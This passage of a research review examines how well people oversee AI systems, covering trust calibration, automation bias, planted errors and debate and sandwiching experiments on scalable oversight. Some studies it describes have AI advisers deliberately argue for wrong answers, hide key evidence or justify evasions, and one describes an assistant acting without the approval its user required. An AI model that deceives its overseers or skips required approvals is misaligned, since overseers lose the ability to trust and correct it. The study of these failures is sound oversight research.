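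The improvement that Tang and colleagues found looks more encouraging, though much of it may be due to the agent rather than its overseers. In an earlier phase without overseers, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and paused to ask the user at the other five. When people watched the recordings, avoidance was between 91% and 100% for those 11 patterns and between 25% and 82% for the other five. The five are the better test of the overseers because the agent had needed a human decision on them.

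Watching also did not help in every task. The table in Tang and colleagues' paper shows that people did better under oversight in ten of the 16 tasks, equally well (at 100%) in four and worse in two, although the text says they did better in 14. The larger decline was on a site that made registration look compulsory, where avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Each of these rates comes from only about 11 people, so a change of that size could easily be chance.

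The study also has a problem with false alarms, because every website contained a dark pattern. Participants could avoid the trap without recognizing it by skipping the rest of a recording, so someone who skipped every recording would have scored very well. Tang and colleagues report that people often skipped when the agent behaved unexpectedly. In the questionnaires, participants reported not noticing a dark pattern in 66% of cases when watching the agent and 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

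The artificial websites, at least, may not have distorted the results much for people working alone. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns that researchers inserted into live websites, close to the 72% average on Tang's imitation websites.

### When the outcome arrives late

Participants in all of these studies could have checked the work on the spot with enough effort. People who oversee several agents may learn only much later that something went wrong, and then have to work out which agent was responsible. Parakh and Feigh studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). Each of 26 players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, an AI adviser called DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another called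 OffenseAI recommended how many should attack. A game lasted up to seven minutes, and players saw the final score only at the end.

DefenseAI tended to recommend sending several defenders at once as soon as the enemy appeared. Players scored better when they sent defenders later and a few at a time, so this was the advice they most needed to override. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after bad games, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept defending the same way. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser.

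Players may well have blamed the wrong adviser, but the evidence is indirect because Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played. They also asked players after every game how much they trusted each adviser and whether its advice had been wrong, but they did not analyze the answers. A player who delays an attack after losing may not blame OffenseAI, and may just want to keep some aircraft back in case the carrier needs them. The right answer is also less certain than in the programming tasks, because Parakh and Feigh identified the best defense from players' scores and did not prove that it was optimal. The experiment gives stronger evidence that players corrected something of little importance than that they blamed the wrong adviser.

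### What planting gains and loses

Planting mistakes lets researchers give many people the same problem, and knowing the right answer helps with more than scoring. Dissanayake and colleagues knew which test would expose each defect. Without that knowledge, they could not have told a useful test from a pointless one or traced exactly where each attempt failed.

A drawback of planting mistakes is that researchers decide which errors exist. Planted errors have to be small enough to fit the task and clear enough to score, and agents' own mistakes may be neither. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds in a programming course with 917 students. The students described a program in words, and an AI model wrote it. If the code failed hidden tests, the students received it with the model's own bug. If it passed, the system asked the model to plant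 a bug, such as a loop that started one position too far along, and usually gave students the altered version.

Students who responded to the first buggy program in a task by editing it got it working without further help from the AI 92% of the time if the bug was planted and 63% if it was natural. The median edit was four characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones. This difference doesn't prove that planting makes a bug easier to fix, because the system planted bugs only where the model had already succeeded, probably on easier problems or with clearer instructions from the student. But any study that plants errors in correct solutions has the same bias, because its errors are always a small change away from the right answer. Natural errors often come from a misunderstanding of the task and may require rewriting much of the program. The students also knew from the failed tests that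 something was wrong, so their success rates don't measure whether they would have noticed the bugs themselves.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoided some of this artificiality by using an agent's real mistakes, but they still had to choose which runs to show. In their third study, they arranged for half of the answers to be wrong, so that proportion does not reflect the agent's actual error rate.

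Participants in these experiments also rarely set the goal themselves. Dissanayake's participants received a page of somebody else's requirements, whereas the working developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had often planned the work with the agent beforehand. In the later Magentic-UI studies, participants had to imagine that they had asked the question. A person who really wanted the answer might remember a requirement that a stranger would overlook, or might not care about it. In the first of those studies, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of a website's six tuna appetizers and decided that five was "probably good enough." The participant had let an error through by the wording of the task, but the decision would have been sensible for someone planning a party.

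## Measuring whether people trust an AI as much as they should

An overseer cannot check everything an agent does, so they have to trust some of its work. Leaving most of that work unchecked may be sensible if the agent is nearly always right, but is reckless if it is wrong half the time. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability. Most evidence about it comes from a much simpler situation than supervising an agent, in which a person answers a question with the help of one piece of advice.

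### The advice task

The participant first answers a question alone, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. They then see advice that the researcher has made right or wrong, and give a final answer. Psychologists have long used this design to study how people take advice from each other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 had participants answer first. Four studies, including some of those 20, showed the advice along with the question. That is closer to how people encounter an agent's work, but researchers can't tell what participants would have answered alone.

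The advice can be right or wrong, and the participant can follow or reject it, which gives four possible results:

| | Participant follows the advice | Participant rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies, so a single case is weak evidence of either. Someone who rejects correct advice once may have misread the question. With enough cases, a researcher can count rejections of wrong advice as hits and rejections of correct advice as false alarms, then calculate d′ and c as for approval prompts.

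The most informative cases are those where the advice contradicts the participant's first answer, because a participant who already had the same answer will appear to follow the advice whether or not they rely on it. The task also doesn't measure one form of automation bias, overlooking a problem because the system raised no alert, since participants receive advice on every question.

### Switching rate and weight of advice

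When the answer is a choice, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", researchers often report the switching rate, the share of first answers that participants change after seeing the advice. Some count only the cases where the advice differed from the first answer, and others count every case, which gives a much lower rate for the same behavior.

When the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

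weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a developer estimates that a repair will take 10 hours, an AI says 20, and the developer settles on 14. The weight of advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.4, so the developer moved 40% of the way toward the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it. The measure is unreliable when the two estimates are close. If the developer had started at 19 and ended at 22, the weight would be 3, although the estimate had changed by only 3 hours. If the developer and the AI had both said 20, the formula would divide by zero.

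Neither measure shows whether the person should have followed the advice. Moving an estimate from 10 hours to 14 is an improvement if the repair takes 18 hours and a mistake if it takes 9.

A low switching rate is especially easy to misread because it can come from either well-calibrated trust or stubbornness. Suppose Clara and David each disagree with an AI on 20 yes-or-no questions and switch to its answer on two of them, so both have a switching rate of 10%. Clara is very good at the task, and the AI is right in only two of her disagreements. She switches on exactly those two, so her trust is perfectly calibrated and she ends up with all 20 right. David is bad at the task, and the AI is right in 18 of his disagreements. He switches on two of those 18 and stubbornly keeps 16 wrong answers.

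Separating right advice from wrong advice reveals the difference. Clara followed right advice in two of two cases, and David in two of 18. But Clara's perfect score is based on only two cases. Skilled people seldom need correcting, so a researcher needs a long test to measure how well they take advice. Raees and Papangelis excluded several studies from their review because they had measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching.

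An average can also hide that people rely on an AI most when it is most wrong. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova had 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predict other people's scores on a math test with help from a statistical model or from human estimates. According to their summary in Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, students who could adjust the recommendations were less likely to change those with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them by less when they did. Their adjustments lowered accuracy overall, yet students allowed to make them reported more confidence in their predictions.

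### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest of these experiments used a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of urban adults in China and Russia and of all adults in the other seven countries.

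Respondents had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had only 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the airplane clearly. After most answers, a "team member" recommended an identification, and they could then change their answer. The survey randomly varied whether this advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. In a ninth condition, respondents received no advice.

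Respondents switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how often they switched when the adviser disagreed with them, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed and they had no reason to switch. Because the survey randomized whether the advice was right, the adviser should have agreed with respondents about half the time. If hardly anyone switched after agreement, they must have switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

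Respondents switched most often for a human analyst with extensive training. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Respondents who had done badly in practice were also more willing to take an AI's advice. Those with no correct practice answers switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. This makes sense, because people who are bad at a task have more to gain from advice.

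Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in experience with AI, which they measured with an index combining respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They explain this pattern by a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot see its limits.

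The explanation is plausible, but the curve is weak evidence for it. The curve includes every switch, even those from a wrong answer to a right one, so the people in the middle may have been making better use of good advice. The fall at the top is also smaller than it looks. The paper's coefficients predict 16% at an index score of 1, but no respondent scored above 0.9, where they predict about 19%. Only 25 of 9,016 respondents got full marks on both knowledge questions, so the sample included few real experts.

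A chart in the paper's appendix comes closer to measuring calibration by comparing switches that corrected a wrong answer with switches that abandoned a right one. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of good switches rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Random switching would produce 50% for people whose first answers are right about half the time, so the more experienced respondents were apparently telling good advice from bad. The chart leaves out everyone who should have switched and didn't.

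### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people worthless advice from a robot. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could process such images but might be wrong. It disagreed in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right.

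Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment first with 135 students, who met either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one, and then with 423 Americans online.

| Holbrook and colleagues | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
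| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box. Initial confidence was about 66 on a 100-point scale for participants who kept their answers and about 50 for those who changed them.

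Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. Participants did trust the robot more than its actual performance justified, but they never learned who had been right. Suppose a participant thinks she has a 60% chance of being right and the robot has an 80% chance. If they disagree, either she is right and the robot is wrong (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12) or the reverse (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32). By her own estimates, her answer is then right only 27% of the time (0.12 / 0.44), so she should switch. Her mistake is believing that the robot is good at the task, which is natural when researchers have introduced it as a partner.

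Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. This would have been difficult in 12 rounds, because a robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in four or five of them, and this one disagreed in six. The experiment shows that people who are unsure of themselves will readily defer to an AI of unknown quality, but not that they would keep deferring to one they had seen fail.

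Participants also reversed fewer of their "civilian" identifications than their "enemy" ones, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation. They acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets.

### Trust questionnaires and behavior

Asking people how far they trust an AI would be much easier than planting bad advice and seeing who follows it. Researchers have long asked using the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. In the version printed in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people rate statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is reliable" from 1 to 7. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, also describes a three-item version. Scores on both versions change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy,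 and scores on the short one predict whether people *intend* to rely on a system.

People's behavior is harder to predict. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between trust scores and following an AI's recommendations was 0.43, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separated several kinds of trust and found that only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people went along with it, and that this relationship was weak.

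Trust may be an even weaker predictor of whether people check an AI's claims. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, the correlation between trust and checking was 0.01. Frequent users may check out of habit rather than suspicion. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of how much they check, which could have hidden a relationship. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

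People can also rely on a system they distrust because they have nothing better. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, and one said that at 2 a.m. it was the only option. An overseer supervising 50 agents with no time to check them is in a similar position, so a low trust score would not show that the overseer was relying on the agents any less.

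Conversely, people can reject an AI's authority without rejecting its conclusions. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, wrote comments such as "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some of them agreed with the robot's advice but credited their own reasoning. To an observer, someone who follows advice for their own reasons looks the same as someone who defers to it.

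*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough comparison of ratings with behavior. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted its answer in that conversation.

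| Experiment by Jones and colleagues | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, told the truth after each conversation | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, never told the truth | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, told the truth after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, never told the truth | 38% | 48% |

Participants adjusted their reliance to the adviser's record only if someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

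Their ratings reflected the advisers' reliability more than their behavior did. Unsure participants who were never told the correct answers still noticed that the reliable adviser had made fewer mistakes, but they followed the unreliable one just as often. Among those who did receive feedback, 61% adopted the last answer of the adviser that had always been wrong, yet their average rating for whether they would follow its advice in real life was only 2.5 out of 7. The 61% is less unreasonable than it seems, because these participants were close to guessing, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Still, the best response to an adviser that is always wrong is to choose the opposite answer.

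People can rate an adviser poorly and still change their answer because they find a particular argument convincing. To separate trust in the adviser from the effect of its arguments, Jones and colleagues gave some of the confident participants the adviser's answer without any argument. Only 17% of them adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Much of what looks like trust in a chatbot may therefore be the effect of its arguments. An agent that explains why its command is safe could persuade an overseer in the same way, whatever the overseer thinks of the agent.

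When researchers ask about trust also matters. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give in to it, but they collected the ratings after the task. Some participants may have rated the robot highly because they had just deferred to it 3 or 4 times and wanted to feel that this was reasonable. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a better design for this purpose. On every trial, participants estimate the AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 and choose whether to do the task themselves or delegate it. Researchers can then compare these estimates with the AI's actual accuracy and see whether participants act on them.

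### From one piece of advice to weeks of supervision

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to someone who supervises an agent for hours or weeks. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist human decisions and found that only 51 accounted for the possibility that people's behavior changes as they get used to the algorithm. They divide an algorithm's benefit into an immediate effect, which occurs when someone first uses it, and a habituation effect, the change that comes from having used it before.

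Suppose doctors catch 60 of 100 dangerous cases on their own, 75 on the first day with an AI adviser, and 55 after a month with it, because they have stopped looking carefully themselves. The immediate effect is 15 more cases caught and the habituation effect is 20 fewer, for a net loss of 5. Researchers who studied only the first day would recommend the adviser even though it ends up doing harm.

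Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring both effects by giving people the algorithm at different, randomly chosen times, so that on any given day some are new to it and others are used to it. Their design also takes the algorithm away from some people to see whether their own skills have improved or decayed. They developed the design for algorithms that recommend a single decision and stay the same during the trial. Coding agents meet neither condition, although Wang and Baiocchi think the same concerns apply to them.

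Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the AI was high from the first conversation and fell only when participants learned of its mistakes. They had expected people to distrust it at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. If overseers at work seldom find out which of their approvals were wrong, they may go on trusting an agent about as much as they did on the first day, and a one-day experiment would be a fair guide to their trust. But the evidence for this is limited to five conversations in one sitting, and in the experiment where participants were unsure and received feedback, each conversation lasted little more than a minute.

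Evidence from longer use suggests that trust does change, for reasons that an advice task leaves out. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time despite recognizing its imperfections. They may have learned where it tended to fail, which would be good calibration, or they may have become used to the failures, and a rising trust score would not distinguish between the two.

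Supervising an agent also differs from taking advice because the overseer often has no first answer. A developer who asks an agent to repair a program usually hasn't written a repair of their own, so neither the switching rate nor the weight of advice can be calculated. Making people answer first may also change how they behave, since it gives them an answer to defend. Sabri's students predict what a command will do before they approve it, which is closer to the standard advice task than what most working developers do.

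People can change how they rely on an agent as well as how much. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. On a scale from distrust to trust, fewer approvals would count as more trust and more interruptions as less, but these users may just have found a more efficient way to supervise.

A few researchers have begun to study trust in agents over longer tasks. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people work with agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments, in a simulated environment. Participants could be involved in the agent's planning, its execution, or both. The researchers measured trust and the quality of the results, and concluded that a plausible-looking plan could easily mislead people about how far to trust the agent. Similarly, participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong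 answers because the process seemed reasonable.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) covers a longer period, a simulated week, but participants only read logs of what the assistant did. They rated their trust in it as of the second, fourth and seventh days. In some logs, the assistant acted without the approval the user had asked it to get, although the tasks always turned out well. This usefully tests whether people care how an agent behaves when nothing goes wrong. But the participants had no work of their own to finish and nothing to approve, so their ratings cannot show whether using such an assistant for a week would have made them check it more.

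## Games in which the judge knows less than the AI

A programmer working alone could have found the billing defect in Dissanayake's experiment, given enough time. If AI systems come to know more and reason better than the people overseeing them, those people may no longer be able to find such defects on their own. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

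The problem is hard to study because nobody could grade the work of an AI that surpassed every expert. Researchers therefore create a smaller knowledge gap, usually by hiding information from the judge.

### One round of the hidden-passage game

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) built their game around science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The judge sees a question about a story and two possible answers but cannot read the story. Two debaters have read it, and each must argue for a different answer, whether or not it is right.

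*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off some humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. A debater defending the wrong answer can truthfully quote the ship's remarks about its "masters" and suggest that the masters are bounty hunters. The opponent can reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but cannot prove this with a quotation.

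In Michael's version, the judge begins by stating how likely each answer is, usually close to 50–50. The debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlights real quotations so that the judge can recognize them. The judge replies with questions or comments, revises the probabilities, and ends the debate or asks for another round. Afterward, everyone learns the right answer.

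The judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50–50 scores −1. One who continues twice and ends up 90% sure scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong. Because confident mistakes cost so much, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

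For comparison, some judges get a single adviser instead of two debaters, which researchers call consultancy. The adviser has twice as much space as each debater and argues for the wrong answer half the time, with nobody to point out what the adviser has left out. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case, and an ordinary AI assistant would probably be right more often. Even if debate works better than consultancy, it may therefore not work better than the assistants people already use.

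### What human judges achieved

The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 194 online workers answer questions about stories, with 90 seconds per story, too little time to read it. For some questions, the workers also saw short extracts that writers had picked from the story, and for others they saw both the extracts and an argument for each answer. The extracts helped the workers answer correctly, but adding the arguments did not help further.

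The two-turn experiment added rebuttals and gave 16 judges up to five minutes per judgment. Under the simpler of two scoring schemes, the judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% of the time with only the extracts. The difference was not statistically significant.

Later experiments hid the story completely, and debate did better. Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions with 19 people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, who served as both judges and debaters. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters throughout and collected 953 judgments from 21 people.

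| Experiment | Who argued | Right after a debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Khan's judges were right 60% of the time without help, although that figure comes from a separate set of questions. The rise from 60% to 88% combines the benefits of hearing two sides and seeing genuine quotations from the story. Parrish's experiments gave judges the quotations in both conditions, which isolated the effect of the arguments. That effect was roughly zero.

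Quotations may also account for much of the accuracy of Khan's judges. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When an AI model judged the debates, it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Neither Khan nor Michael tested human judges with quotations alone, which would have been the most informative comparison.

The opponent is still useful, because somebody has to find the right quotation. Khan and colleagues examined every wrong judgment. In 74% of those made with a single adviser, the adviser was hiding key evidence and the judge failed to get it out. In 67% of those made after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Debate seems to help mainly by giving someone a reason to look for evidence the other side would rather leave out.

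The results also depend on how well the wrong side lies. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled Michael's judges 40% of the time, but GPT-4 fooled them only 13%. Judges therefore had little need for an opponent to expose GPT-4's lies, which helps explain why debate had no advantage in the GPT-4 sessions. Khan's debaters and advisers were more persuasive, partly because software picked the most convincing of 16 drafts.

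Michael's judges were right at least 74% of the time, but their scores were less impressive because they lost points for extra rounds and were sometimes very confident in a wrong answer. They scored −0.89 on average after debates between people and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have scored higher by declaring 50–50 at the start and stopping.

Both groups of judges were also unusually well prepared. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. Michael's judges learned the right answer after every session, which real overseers seldom do.

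### Sandwiching

Another way to create a gap is to choose people who lack expertise. In a "sandwiching" experiment, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians would then check how well they had done. Researchers hope to find methods so dependable that the experts are no longer needed.

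Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could question an AI model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered difficult questions from a test called MMLU. The other had five minutes to answer questions about stories like those in the hidden-passage game.

| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
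| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues hired ten, but their design required non-experts, so they excluded the best performer in each group, both of whom had beaten the model without help. The exclusions also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

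People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but this does not prove that they were overseeing it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalyzed earlier results that had seemed to favor a simple oversight method, and suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could explain Bowman's exam result. If participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four choices on the rest, they would get their unaided score of 57%. If they instead accepted the model's answers on the rest, and the model was right on 57% of those questions (its score with the simplest method), they would get about 76%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored.

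Participants' notes show that some didn't simply defer to the model, but asked about each answer choice separately and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. The same calculation predicts 72% for the stories, below the actual 76.8%, so checking may have helped more when participants had a text to check against.

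The distinction matters because deferring to the model looks better as the model improves. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same participants would get about 97% of the exam questions right without catching any mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves. In the new experiments in *Confirmation bias*, simple oversight methods had no overall advantage, and participants grew more confident in the system's answers even when those answers were wrong.

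Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software development, with users who can't fully specify what they want or reliably check the result.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have opinions about the work they oversee, but almost nobody has one about an obscure story from the 1950s. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. They chose 34 people who held mainstream views of the disease and 34 who were skeptical of those views. They gave the AI debaters and advisers scientific sources to cite.

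Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up about half of the correct answers that the adviser disputed. Most of the harm was to judges with mainstream views. The skeptics improved with both methods, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

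A larger experiment relied on gaps in the participants' own knowledge instead of a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technical developments, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each participant answered a question, then either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

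In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase, while in the single-adviser group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Luck may explain part of this contrast, because the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would produce and so had more room to improve by chance. The final scores were only about nine points apart, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Accuracy also rose in two other groups that read debates, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise was significant on its own, but both make it more likely that debate helped.

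Even so, these judges were far less accurate than Khan's, and their confidence was a less reliable sign that they were right. When they were at least 75% confident, Carro's judges were right 74% of the time, while Khan's were right 94% of the time after reading debates in which they took no part. The two studies differed in their questions, judges and evidence. Khan and colleagues had warned that their results might not hold without verified quotations, because a debater could then invent a story to fit the wrong answer.

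Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the debate in small groups, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Combining separate judgments worked better. When the researchers counted votes by group and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In an earlier study by Khan and colleagues, weighting votes similarly raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

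### When a weaker model is the judge

Many papers on debate have no human judges, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about people. Khan's title, for example, refers to a finding that more persuasive debaters lead judges to more accurate answers, but most of the support for it comes from AI judges. The evidence from people is a smaller comparison, in which human judges were less accurate with two weaker sets of debaters than with GPT-4 Turbo debaters.

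AI judges can also respond differently from people. In Khan's experiment, AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 88% for people, and they tended to favor longer arguments. In Carro's, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Another problem is that a model trained on much of the internet may already know the answers, which would explain the high starting scores.

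Some of this research has a different purpose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weak model give better scores for training a stronger one. But a related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommends checking whether the judge verifies a criticism or takes the critic's word for it, and this check would be just as useful with people.

### Is missing information like missing ability?

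In the hidden-passage game, the judge lacks information rather than ability. Michael's judges could reason as well as the debaters, since they were the same people in different roles, and they could understand the right quotation once they saw it. They were like someone watching a chess game with half the board covered, who might understand a move after seeing one more square. A judge who lacked ability would be like a beginner who can see the whole board but cannot understand a grandmaster's move.

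A more capable AI might create the second kind. An overseer might see every file and every step of the AI's reasoning and still be unable to tell whether the reasoning was sound. An honest opponent could point to the faulty step, but the overseer might not understand the objection either. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a "limited notion of expertise gap" and that the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for a judge.

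Defenders of these games reply that a controlled gap between judge and AI is the only kind researchers can score today. Carro and colleagues argue that no current experiment can fully reproduce the supervision of a superhuman system, so all of them must use an imperfect substitute. Khan and colleagues also had a practical reason to hide the text. They had first tried a gap in ability, with GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging, but the debates did not help. Hiding the text let them use a competent judge who still had to rely on the debaters.

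The reply is right about an AI that surpasses every expert, but the gap does not have to be one of information. Researchers can also score judges when the gap is one of skill between ordinary people and experts. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to do this. Five people who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a short program would produce, with help from AI debaters or a single adviser. The researchers could score these judges because running the program gives the right answer.

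In two small pilots, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates in both, and in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 sessions with a single adviser. The AI models were very bad at defending wrong answers, so these scores do not show that people can supervise work they don't understand. One model claimed that a program would count "Hello world" as a sentence beginning with "I" because of its "abstract logic". Judges could catch such evasions without knowing any programming. The researchers concluded that the setting was invalid and dropped the project in that form.

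The experiment would be worth repeating with models that lie more convincingly. Current models may be persuasive enough, since Carro's judges were no more accurate after questioning a newer model than they had been before. The evidence that debate helps people still comes mainly from cases in which they lacked facts rather than skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production, so there is also no record of real use to compare this evidence with.

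The games may better model a more ordinary problem, in which a developer has five minutes to review an agent's long log. The developer could understand the log but does not have time to read it, much like Parrish's and Bowman's participants with their stories. Parrish's results suggest that a few well-chosen extracts from the log would help the developer, but that adding the agent's argument for its own work would not.

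## Wargames on AI weapons and conflict escalation

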